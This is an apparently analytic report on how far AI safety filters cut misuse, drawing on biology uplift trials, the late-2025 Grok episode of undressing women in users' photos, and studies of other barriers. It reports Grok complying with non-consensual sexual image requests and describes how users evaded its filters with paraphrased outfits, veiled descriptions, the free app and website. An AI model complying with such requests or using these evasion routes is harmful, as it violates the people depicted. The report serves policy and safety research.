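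The largest laboratory trial so far suggests that this upper limit was low for biology in mid-2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly split 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, into two groups of about equal size. One group used only the internet, and the other also used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI models. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones.

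The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Safety classifiers cannot explain this result, because Hong and colleagues report that they were not switched on. Parry, Williams and colleagues also report, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, that the experiment used some models without their biosecurity safeguards. The models probably kept some refusal training, but the tasks were ordinary laboratory work with little to refuse. In the formula's terms, the trial compared something close to p_pre with p_none. Taken at face value, the result implies that classifiers would have had nothing to prevent.

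The trial was too small to take at face value. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. There were also signs that AI helped. Of the people with AI, 68.8% grew the cells, against 55.3% of those without, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A perfect filter would prevent about 30% of AI users' successes at such a task if the true factor is 1.42, and about 62% if it is 2.62. The worked example makes filters look far more useful than this evidence does, because it assumes the unfiltered model makes success eight times as likely. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

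Most experts had expected more. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without.

The survey also gives a rough idea of how laboratory uplift might affect real-world risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when they imagined a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. On those figures, perfect filters on every model would remove a little over half of the risk in that scenario. The rest would come from laboratory accidents, which the definition includes, and from people who can manage without AI. These are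 guesses about a very rare event, and the forecasters had just misjudged the actual trial.

Uplift also varies by subject, and it can be small even when a model's answers are excellent. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little or no relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. Some had an AI model that was not yet released, and others had only internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

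By one measure, plans made with the model contained expert-level instructions in all four subjects. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over internet search only for radiological attacks. Blocking even an excellent answer does little to reduce risk if a search engine would have led the user to a similar one.

### What newer models have changed

The AI models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to find out why the models had helped so little. A popular explanation was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by working in a laboratory.

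The original figures for the DNA-assembly task seemed to support that explanation. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had asked for several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. Some of the other 31 might have failed at the lab work anyway. Still, more people seem to have failed because of wrong choices that a better adviser could have corrected than because they lacked manual skill.

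Choosing the fragments is done on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that older models made. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but they compared the quality of the advice and did not run another laboratory trial, and good advice doesn't guarantee that a novice can carry it out.

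Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their evidence is their own long experience in laboratories, which is useful but weaker than a trial. If they are right, the most that a filter can reduce biological risk will increase as the models' advice improves.

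*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the laboratory trial with the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI more than tripled novices' accuracy. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. If this holds in other fields, filters have more to prevent when the harm is done entirely on a computer, as in hacking.

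In a more recent trial, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used either the company's Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help, citing the small number of participants and one significant outlier. Those are good reasons to think the trial could not measure the effect, but they don't show that there was none. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

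Waiting for proof of uplift before building filters would be risky, because the proof takes so long to gather. The 2025 trial took four people more than a year to set up, and four new leading models came out while it ran, according to a post by one of its authors on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The post argues that companies should develop safeguards before trials show an urgent need for them. Classifiers probably take months to build, and running them early gives developers time to reduce false positives.

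The post also warns that trials may understate how much AI can help people in the real world, because participants are still learning to use it. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models diagnose problems. The author thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a hosted model if misuse is unlikely, because the company can tighten the filters later. That reasoning fails for a model that its developer cannot withdraw.

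## What happened to misuse when Grok's image filters were tightened?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tightened its image filters only after the harm had begun. In late December 2025, large numbers of people on X, the social network that xAI owned, started asking its chatbot Grok to undress women in other users' photographs, and Grok complied. In January 2026 the company restricted the feature in two steps. Several groups were already counting the images, so this is the closest thing available to a natural experiment on filters: a change that researchers didn't arrange but can use to compare behaviour before and after.

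Grok has a public account on X. Anybody could reply to a stranger's post and ask Grok to alter the photo in it, and the result appeared in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps it used to take to make and publish a fake sexual image of a real person: getting a tool, finding a photo, generating the image in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply could replace all four steps. Simple, direct requests worked without a jailbreak, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics.

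X offered users a feature for editing real photos on 29 December, according to Newswav. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. On the night of 8–9 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 14 January (the 15th in Europe), it announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The block also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

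### Counting the surge

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports how many images Grok's account posted on X, using data from an analytics company. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's picture and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The reporters ran 525,000 of the January images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

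The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted from 29 December, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000 across all the images.

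CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, and its researchers didn't look at the prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The 3 million estimate therefore includes both altered photos of real people and pictures generated from text alone, so it can't be used as a count of victims.

Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), analysed 24 hours of output from Grok's X account on 5–6 January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The other top five websites for such content "averaged 79" an hour.

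News outlets disagree about whether the figure of 79 is for all five sites combined or for each one. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats it as the combined output, which would make Grok's output about 85 times as large. Bloomberg's wording more naturally means 79 per site, which would make the total about 395 and the ratio about 17. The lower ratio is safer to quote, but it is still rough because Grok's figure includes merely suggestive pictures, while the figure for the other sites covers only undressing.

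Oh's numbers are also hard to reconcile with the others. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, whereas the total from Conger and colleagues works out at about 20,000. Perhaps Grok produced fewer images than usual on 5–6 January, or Oh's method missed many posts. All the counts are still in the thousands of sexualised images an hour.

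### After the restrictions

Only AI Forensics has published the same measure from before and after the filters were tightened. Its first measurement, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), covered 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, collected without selecting for content. Google's Gemini model classified the images, and 53% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave matching proportions. AI Forensics reported later in January that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. It doesn't say how many images the second figure is based on or how it collected them, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a drop from over half to under a tenth.

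The number of such pictures almost certainly fell along with their share. It would have held steady or risen only if Grok's total output had grown more than fivefold over the same fortnight, and the total almost certainly shrank. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, though they don't give a figure in their text.

The only hourly count for the days after the paywall comes from a weak source. The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, an unsourced news summary, attributes to Oh a figure of roughly 1,500 harmful images an hour, or about 60% of Grok's public image output. If that is right, the number fell by 78% from Oh's earlier count. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the paywall, according to AI Forensics, so the fall matches what would happen if every free user stopped and every paying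 user carried on as before, though the match may be chance.

Making images also seems to have become a much smaller part of what people did with Grok in public, though the evidence is rough. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts addressed to Grok in late December were requests for images. Fontana and colleagues collected just over 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, and Grok had produced an image in only 51,477 of them, about 2.5%. Some of this tenfold difference arises because the first figure counts requests and the second counts finished images, and many requests must have gone unmet after the paywall.

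Fontana and colleagues then looked for non-consensual sexual images in the 50,041 of those conversations whose pictures they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received it. One of the researchers reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

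The true rate could be somewhat higher. The researchers checked the model by labelling 200 conversations themselves, but the model had labelled only 100 of these harmless. If it had missed one abusive conversation in that 100, that would correspond to about 470 in the whole dataset, enough to raise the rate from 3% to 4%. Another 1,436 conversations were missing their pictures, possibly because X or the users had deleted them. If all of these conversations had been abusive, the rate would have been nearly 6%.

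| Measured by | Dates | What counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Anyone sexualised, including in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Women in sexualised images | at least 41% |
| Oh | 5–6 January | Suggestive or undressing images | 85% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | below 10% |
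| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | A user asked for a sexual image of a real person and got it | about 3% (of conversations with an image) |

The table's figures of 53%, 10% and 3% do not establish a steady decline, because the last one uses a much narrower definition. For example, AI Forensics counts a picture of an invented woman in a bikini, but Fontana and colleagues do not. Fontana and colleagues also say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell, since all their data come from after the restrictions.

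### Which change made the difference?

AI Forensics took its second measurement on 13–14 January, and X announced its block on the 14th. Most of the fall in the share therefore came before the block X announced, so the announcement can't explain it. X may have begun blocking such requests earlier without saying so. When the paywall appeared on 9 January, X also seemed to have restricted the kinds of image the account would make, according to 1001rss' *Senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from app stores*, relaying NBC News.

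The paywall probably didn't cause the fall in the share by itself, and a quiet change to the filter explains it better. Suppose the paywall removed all the free users and paying users kept making the same requests. The overall share could then drop from 53% to below 10% only if minimal attire had always featured in under 10% of paying users' pictures and about 65% of everyone else's. Nobody has published that breakdown, but such a wide gap seems unlikely. Ashley St Clair, a commentator targeted with such images, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified subscribers (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

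The paywall better explains the fall in numbers. Subscriptions start at only $8 a month, but paying also means handing over details that the company or the police could use to trace the user. Many critics expected little from the change. The British prime minister's spokesperson said it turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service", and Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that a month's subscription would not stop people from making them. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, thought the change might "marginally reduce volume". The critics were right that the abuse would continue, but the reduction looks much more than marginal.

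Users and the company also faced other pressures in the same two weeks. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. The next day Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 12 January, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation the same day. Some users may have stopped misusing Grok because they feared punishment, and users in Malaysia and Indonesia lost ordinary access to it.

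The craze, which Musk's post helped set off, might also have faded without any restriction, as internet fads usually do. That would explain a drop in the number of pictures better than the change in their content. More than half of the images in Bouchaud's eight-day sample showed people in minimal attire, and six of those days came before Musk's post. This argument is weaker because Bouchaud didn't report the share for each day, and the last two days may have supplied a large part of the sample.

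The filter probably accounts for much of the change in what Grok posted, and the paywall for much of the change in how often it posted, but nobody can say how much each contributed. Daily figures for requests, refusals and finished images would do much to separate the two effects, and X presumably has them. Fontana and colleagues applied for official access to X's data in late 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a way to study large platforms, but X rejected the application.

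### What still got through

Conger and colleagues found that after the announced block, Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Fontana and colleagues' data show a similar pattern some weeks later. "Bikini" had been one of the most common words in the December requests that Bouchaud collected. In the later sample, only 5.2% of confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, while 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit. The filter seems to have caught the best-known request much more reliably than its variations. Many of the later requests also combined several small changes, each of which can look innocent without the photo.

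Confirmed cases of abuse on X appeared throughout the five weeks, usually at a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations, with one day slightly above 6%. An AI model classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but it agreed with the researchers on targets' categories only 52% of the time.

People found simple ways around the paywall within hours of its introduction, according to Tech Brew (2026). TechSpot reported that the restriction covered only public replies to Grok, and that non-subscribers could still edit images elsewhere on X. The separate Grok app also remained free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

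Grok's own website was the largest gap. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, found that it required no login, payment or identity check. In CIR's *Grok'd*, a staff member describes using the site to edit a childhood photo of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini. The site and app would also produce much more explicit images than the account on X. WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reports that Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, could still generate photorealistic nudity there after the block. WIRED's own testers used free accounts to remove the clothes from pictures of two men.

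Reuters tested the chatbot more systematically. Nine of its reporters asked Grok to alter photos of clothed people, often adding that the person had not consented (*Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests, according to TechStory. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. The requests were made on 14–16 January, according to dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*, so some may have come before the new block was fully working. But the block covered only the public account, and the reporters used the chatbot privately.

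Unlike the counts from X, this test measured how often Grok complied when asked. Reporters' direct requests succeeded 82% of the time, so the private chatbot had very little protection of this kind. The Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that the public account had stopped producing "the same flood".

Other evidence about the private product is patchier. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. It doesn't explain how it chose them, so we can't infer what share of all private use was sexual. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that Grok refused a request from Euronews for a sexual image the next day. Some users also told WIRED that they could no longer make what they used to. The private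 product may have had some filters by then, but they worked inconsistently.

In June 2026, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Users were getting them by using veiled descriptions instead of direct requests, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a WIRED investigation. By then, Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that xAI's new limits were effective. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over the images, as Harrison Dupré reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

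### Casual users and persistent ones

The episode supports the argument that friction reduces casual misuse. Grok posted millions of images in nine days when a fake image took one free reply and the owner of the network was joking about the results. After users had to pay and Grok began to refuse the most popular request, far fewer such images appeared on X, even though free alternatives were easy to reach and the press was reporting on them. Many people who would type a short reply under a stranger's photo were apparently unwilling to do much more than that, at least in public.

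CIR also concludes that even basic safeguards can be effective, citing the fact that large-scale abuse of ChatGPT and Google's image generator, Nano Banana, has been far less visible than abuse of Grok. It found that more than half of the abusive requests it collected in one hour on 7 January used similar or repeated wording, which a simple filter could have caught. The comparison between products is weaker than it looks, because ChatGPT doesn't post its pictures publicly under the victim's own photo, so abuse of it would be less visible even if it were just as common.

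All the counts from X cover only images that the Grok account itself posted. They leave out pictures that people made on Grok's website and then posted by hand or sent to the victim's colleagues, as well as pictures made by people who moved to dedicated undressing sites. There are no published figures for how many images Grok's website produced before and after the restrictions. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that Grok posted fewer such pictures in public, which matters to the women who had been finding them under their own posts, but it doesn't establish that people made fewer overall.

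Some users on X did keep going. Of the 839 users responsible for the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 170 had more than one case, and together they accounted for 56% of the total. The nine most active accounted for 20%, an average of 34 cases each. The researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, so the real numbers must be higher. They suggest that restricting repeat requesters could reduce the abuse without eliminating it. Banning nine accounts would cost less than building a better classifier, provided that their owners didn't open new ones.

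These users were persistent, but they were repeating a request that often worked, and nothing suggests that any of them spent days looking for a bypass, let alone the months that someone might spend on a biological weapon. xAI had also gone from almost no filter on X to a fairly weak one. We therefore can't infer from the fall in casual abuse what a strong filter would do against someone with a serious plan. Even for this kind of harm, a stalker who wanted one picture of one woman could have got it from Grok's website throughout January, and the counts from X would not include it.

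## What do easily passed barriers achieve in other fields?

Researchers in other fields have studied barriers like Grok's for longer. Some studies used random assignment and others recorded what people did instead, but the Grok counts include neither random assignment nor such records. A determined person can get past every one of these barriers, but some seem to have prevented a great deal, while one prevented very little. The differences between them help in judging what to expect of AI filters.

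### A net under a bridge

Suicide prevention offers the strongest case for barriers that can be passed, because a suicidal crisis is often brief and a barrier only has to delay someone until it ends. Since 1 January 2024, a net has run along the full 1.7 miles of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, according to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *Suicide Deterrent Net*. Its stiff wire mesh would probably injure someone who fell onto it but not kill them. The district's general manager, Denis Mulligan, says in SFist's *Two Years In, Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Prevention Nets* (2026) that officials were "candid up front that nothing's 100 percent".

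Deaths at the Golden Gate Bridge fell by 73% in the 12 months after workers finished the suicide prevention net, compared with the period before installation began, according to an *Injury Prevention* study summarised in BMJ Group's *Findings highlight the importance of barriers to prevent suicides by jumping*. KTVU's *Golden Gate Bridge suicide prevention net a success two years in* reports eight deaths in 2024 and four in 2025. A 73% fall to eight deaths would imply about 30 a year before the net. SFist reports an earlier average of 40 a year, which would make the fall 80%.

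These counts cover one bridge, so they can't show whether people died somewhere else instead. The best-known evidence on that question dates from 1978, when Richard Seiden, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed up 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. This figure may overstate the benefit of barriers, since people whom somebody had time to stop were perhaps less set on dying, and some presumably got help afterwards. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person stopped in one place will simply go to another.

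Smaller medicine packs are a weaker barrier than a net, but they seem to work too. In 1998 Britain capped how much of a common painkiller shops could sell in one pack. Hawton and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2013 that overdose deaths from it were 43% lower over the next 11 years than expected from the earlier trend. The cap doesn't stop anyone who plans ahead. It probably works because people in a crisis tend to use whatever is already at home.

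Some AI misuse may be impulsive in the same way. Someone who wants a humiliating picture of a former partner on the night of a break-up may not want it a week later, but someone making a pathogen has to stay committed for months. The net also differs from an AI filter because it is a physical barrier. Everyone who goes to the bridge faces the same net, and one person getting past it doesn't make it easier for the next.

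### Blocking searches for child abuse material

Search engines are a closer comparison. In July 2013 the British prime minister called on Google and Microsoft to stop people from finding child sexual abuse material (CSAM) through their search engines. In November both companies announced they were removing such material from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings on certain searches. People could still use another search engine or a peer-to-peer network, where users share files directly. Jim Gamble, a former head of Britain's child-protection police agency, objected that abusers used those networks, not search engines, so the change would only "mask the symptoms" (Lancaster University, 2013).

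Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, used Google Trends, which shows the relative popularity of searches, to track 72 English search terms closely associated with CSAM and 100 associated with adult pornography from January 2011 to August 2014. Searches for CSAM fell by 67%, while searches for adult pornography held steady. Gamble also seems to have underestimated how many people search for CSAM openly. Google's warning still appeared on about 20 million queries a month in late 2024, including some innocent ones, according to Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*.

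Steel also checked whether people turned away by Google had moved to Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar blocks. Searches for CSAM on Yandex neither fell nor rose. Americans who used Yandex were 33 times as likely to be looking for CSAM as their overall use of the site would predict, but they had apparently found the site before the blocking began. Steel could not rule out a move to peer-to-peer networks or to the dark web, where sites and visitors are anonymous, so a fall in searches does not prove that people viewed less CSAM.

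The timing also casts doubt on the filter's role, because the drop began in July, four months before the companies announced their measures. They may have started work quietly in the summer, as Steel believes, but the prime minister's speech made headlines around the world and could have frightened people by itself. Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance of the internet had also begun that June. Steel acknowledges that he can't attribute the fall to a single event. Most of these searches did disappear from Google, and the filter is the most likely cause, but not a certain one.

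Strikingly few people seem to have taken the nearest alternative. A decade later, *How to implement online warnings to prevent use of CSAM* (2023), from the Australian Institute of Criminology, still described some search engines as having little or no detection, and cited researchers who thought anyone with "a modicum of skill" could find the material. It also listed impulsive risk-taking among the reasons people view such material. Perhaps many of those who stopped didn't want it enough to learn where else to look.

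Searchers share ways around filters too. They use coded terms that change quickly, and about a fifth of the most popular ones in 2014 were not on the list Steel had made in 2009. But people using a new code word can find only what the search engine still indexes, and Google had been removing the material itself. A jailbroken model usually still has the dangerous knowledge, so the evidence from search probably overstates how well AI filters work, except where developers have kept that knowledge out of the model.

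### What a warning adds

Google and Microsoft removed material and added warnings at about the same time, so Steel could not separate their effects. A group of mostly Australian researchers has tested warnings alone, in three randomised trials. They built a working bodybuilding website, advertised it to young men on social media, and placed advertisements on it for a fake pornography site. Some visitors who clicked these went straight to the fake site's entrance page, and others first saw a full-screen warning. The researchers recorded who clicked "enter", which led only to a message that the site was down for maintenance. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of crime-prevention research, the fake site purported to offer "barely legal" pornography, meaning adults who look younger, because law and ethics ruled out using child sexual abuse material.

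*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) tested four warnings. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) used a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared threats with offers of help.

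| Year of publication | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48–62% |
| 2022 | 528 | 60% | 38–43% |
| 2024 | 474 | about 75% | 35–47% |

Depending on the message, the warnings cut attempts by between 15% and a little over half. In the 2021 trial, the two most effective warnings were that viewing the material might be illegal and lead to arrest, and that police could trace visitors. In the 2024 trial, messages offering help also worked. The odds of turning back were about five times as high with a threat as with no message, and three to four times as high with an offer of help.

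Part of the effect may come from the extra screen rather than the wording of the warning. Everyone who saw a warning had to click through that screen, and no group saw a blank screen with the same buttons. The four messages in the 2021 trial did not all work equally well, which suggests that wording matters, but each group had fewer than 100 people. The trials also measured only one click, by men who had come across an advertisement on a fitness site, and it is unknown what those who turned back looked at instead.

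Warnings on real services reach people with a stronger interest. In Britain, Pornhub has shown a warning on searches that suggest an interest in CSAM since early 2021, and in March 2022 it added a chatbot that points people to a confidential helpline. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, examined about 2.2 million sessions in which a search had triggered the warning. In almost 82% of these sessions, the warning was triggered only once. This figure doesn't measure the warning's effect, because some people would have searched once and moved on anyway, and the researchers had no data from before the warnings began.

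Their other figures are more informative. The share of all searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022, after the chatbot was introduced. It was 0.088% in July 2023, when the chatbot was switched off for most of the month. Other things changed over those two years, so this is suggestive at best. After a warning, most people who had come looking for CSAM stayed on the site and watched its legal videos, which were the nearest substitute and much less harmful. In 5,637 sessions, about 0.3% of those warned, users carried on searching as if the warnings weren't there.

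Google's old message mostly told people how to report CSAM. In February 2025, the company replaced it in several countries with one that stressed the consequences of looking for CSAM and offered confidential help. Umbach and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, compared nine of these countries with five where Google showed no message, before and after the change. The new wording lowered the share of sessions with a further CSAM search by 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 5.0). Because the new message replaced an existing warning, the effect of having any warning could be considerably larger.

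Few people accept the offer of help. People clicked through to a support service in 0.73% of the Google sessions, and the Pornhub chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but led to only 490 recorded visits to the helpline's website. The offer may still make the warning more persuasive to people who don't click. Umbach and colleagues point out that a person who gave up searching looks the same in Google's logs as one who switched to Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity.

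An AI company could easily copy this approach. It often knows which account sent a request, so it could truthfully warn users that it keeps records. Its refusals could also direct users to something harmless, as Pornhub's warnings seem to have done by accident. But users see a warning only if the filter detects what they are asking for, so someone who pastes in a jailbreak that the filter misses won't see one.

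### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of pornography to verify that visitors were adults, and two dozen other states later passed similar laws. Pornhub added age checks in Louisiana but blocked everyone in nearly all the other states with such laws. XVideos, a large competitor based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. Users could therefore switch to a site with no checks or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

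Many people responded to age-verification laws by turning to pornography sites without age checks or to VPNs. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used search patterns in states without such laws to estimate how people in the affected states would have searched if the laws hadn't passed. Over the three months after a law took effect, Google searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than expected, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs 23.6% higher. The researchers had registered their method in advance, and the results held up across 3,200 variations of the analysis. The pattern was much the same in Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open and received only confirmation that a visitor was over 18, so even a fairly painless check sent people elsewhere when a similar site didn't have one.

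The published version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), concludes that the laws probably reduced the total amount of pornography people watched, but its search data can't establish this. Google Trends measures each term against its own peak, so one site's loss can't be weighed against another's gain. General searches for "porn" rose by 4.3%. Google also locates people by their internet address, so a Texan using a VPN can appear to be searching from outside Texas.

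Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, had better data. They used a panel of about 550,000 American internet users who had agreed to let a research company record their browsing, so they could see visits to a site whether or not the person used a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites before the restrictions:

- about 50 were on sites that never restricted access, and stayed there
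- 30 continued on the restricted sites through VPNs
- 10 moved to unrestricted sites
- 10 stopped.

The laws therefore cut viewing by about 10%. They eliminated a fifth of the 50 hours that the restrictions affected. The researchers found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, a shift that critics of the laws had feared.

The panel includes only adults, although the laws are meant to protect children. Brown and colleagues argue that the youngest adults are a reasonable guide to teenagers, and an analyst at the Phoenix Center, a think tank, expects minors to be especially good with VPNs, but neither has data on minors. The panel also misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers. Britain has since introduced its own age checks, and BetaNews' *Age verification laws are killing web traffic* describes a *Washington Post* investigation that found a similar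 pattern there, with sites that complied losing visitors and sites that didn't gaining them.

For AI, the most worrying part of the Pornhub case is that 60% of the blocked hours went through VPNs. Setting up a VPN takes no more skill than installing an app, and it then works on every visit. A universal jailbreak that anyone can copy is just as easy to use and reuse. However, an AI company can patch a jailbreak once it notices it, whereas Pornhub opposed the laws it was complying with and had little reason to look for VPN users.

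### Why some barriers worked better

The results differed most between the search engines and the pornography sites, though users of both could reach an alternative in a few seconds. Searches for CSAM on Google fell by two thirds with no visible move to Yandex, but people continued four fifths of the blocked hours of pornography viewing by another route.

Differences in measurement may explain some of this gap. Brown and colleagues could follow a person from one site to another. Steel had only totals, and tracking individual devices might have revealed a good deal of displacement that those totals missed.

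The rest probably has several causes, including how much of the market the barrier covered. Google and Microsoft together handled 86% of American searches, and they acted at about the same time. The sites that ignored the age-verification laws already had half of the viewing hours, so a blocked user often knew one of them. This suggests that an AI filter is more effective when the other leading models have one too, and that a single lax competitor matters most if it is well known and nearly as good.

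A barrier's effect also depends on people's attitude to it. An adult who watches legal pornography is following a habit, has done nothing wrong and has little to fear from using a VPN. A person searching for CSAM is breaking the law in most countries, and a warning reminds them of that. AI filters apply to both kinds of user. Someone who wants help with a fraud may take a refusal as a sign that the company is watching. A novelist whose violent scene gets blocked will see only an obstacle and feel entitled to get around it or use another model. So a filter that blocks many harmless requests may teach ordinary people how to bypass it, much as the age-verification laws led adults to use VPNs.

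Impulsiveness explains the bridge result better than it explains the others. The men who clicked on the fake advertisement were probably acting on impulse too, and a single screen turned many of them back. But people with a habit keep meeting the barrier, so setting up a VPN once is worth the effort, as the friction formula would predict. Even the best results here come from people who mostly lacked the persistence needed to get round the barrier. None of these studies tested a barrier against a few people with a serious plan and months to spare.

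## Do blocked users simply go elsewhere?

The displacement objection is that a filter on one AI product achieves nothing if users can easily switch to an equally good product without one. Someone who wants to do harm will use the best tool still available, so blocking their first choice matters only if the second is worse, costs more or takes effort to find. Making the filter stronger doesn't answer this objection, because even a perfect filter only sends people to the alternative.

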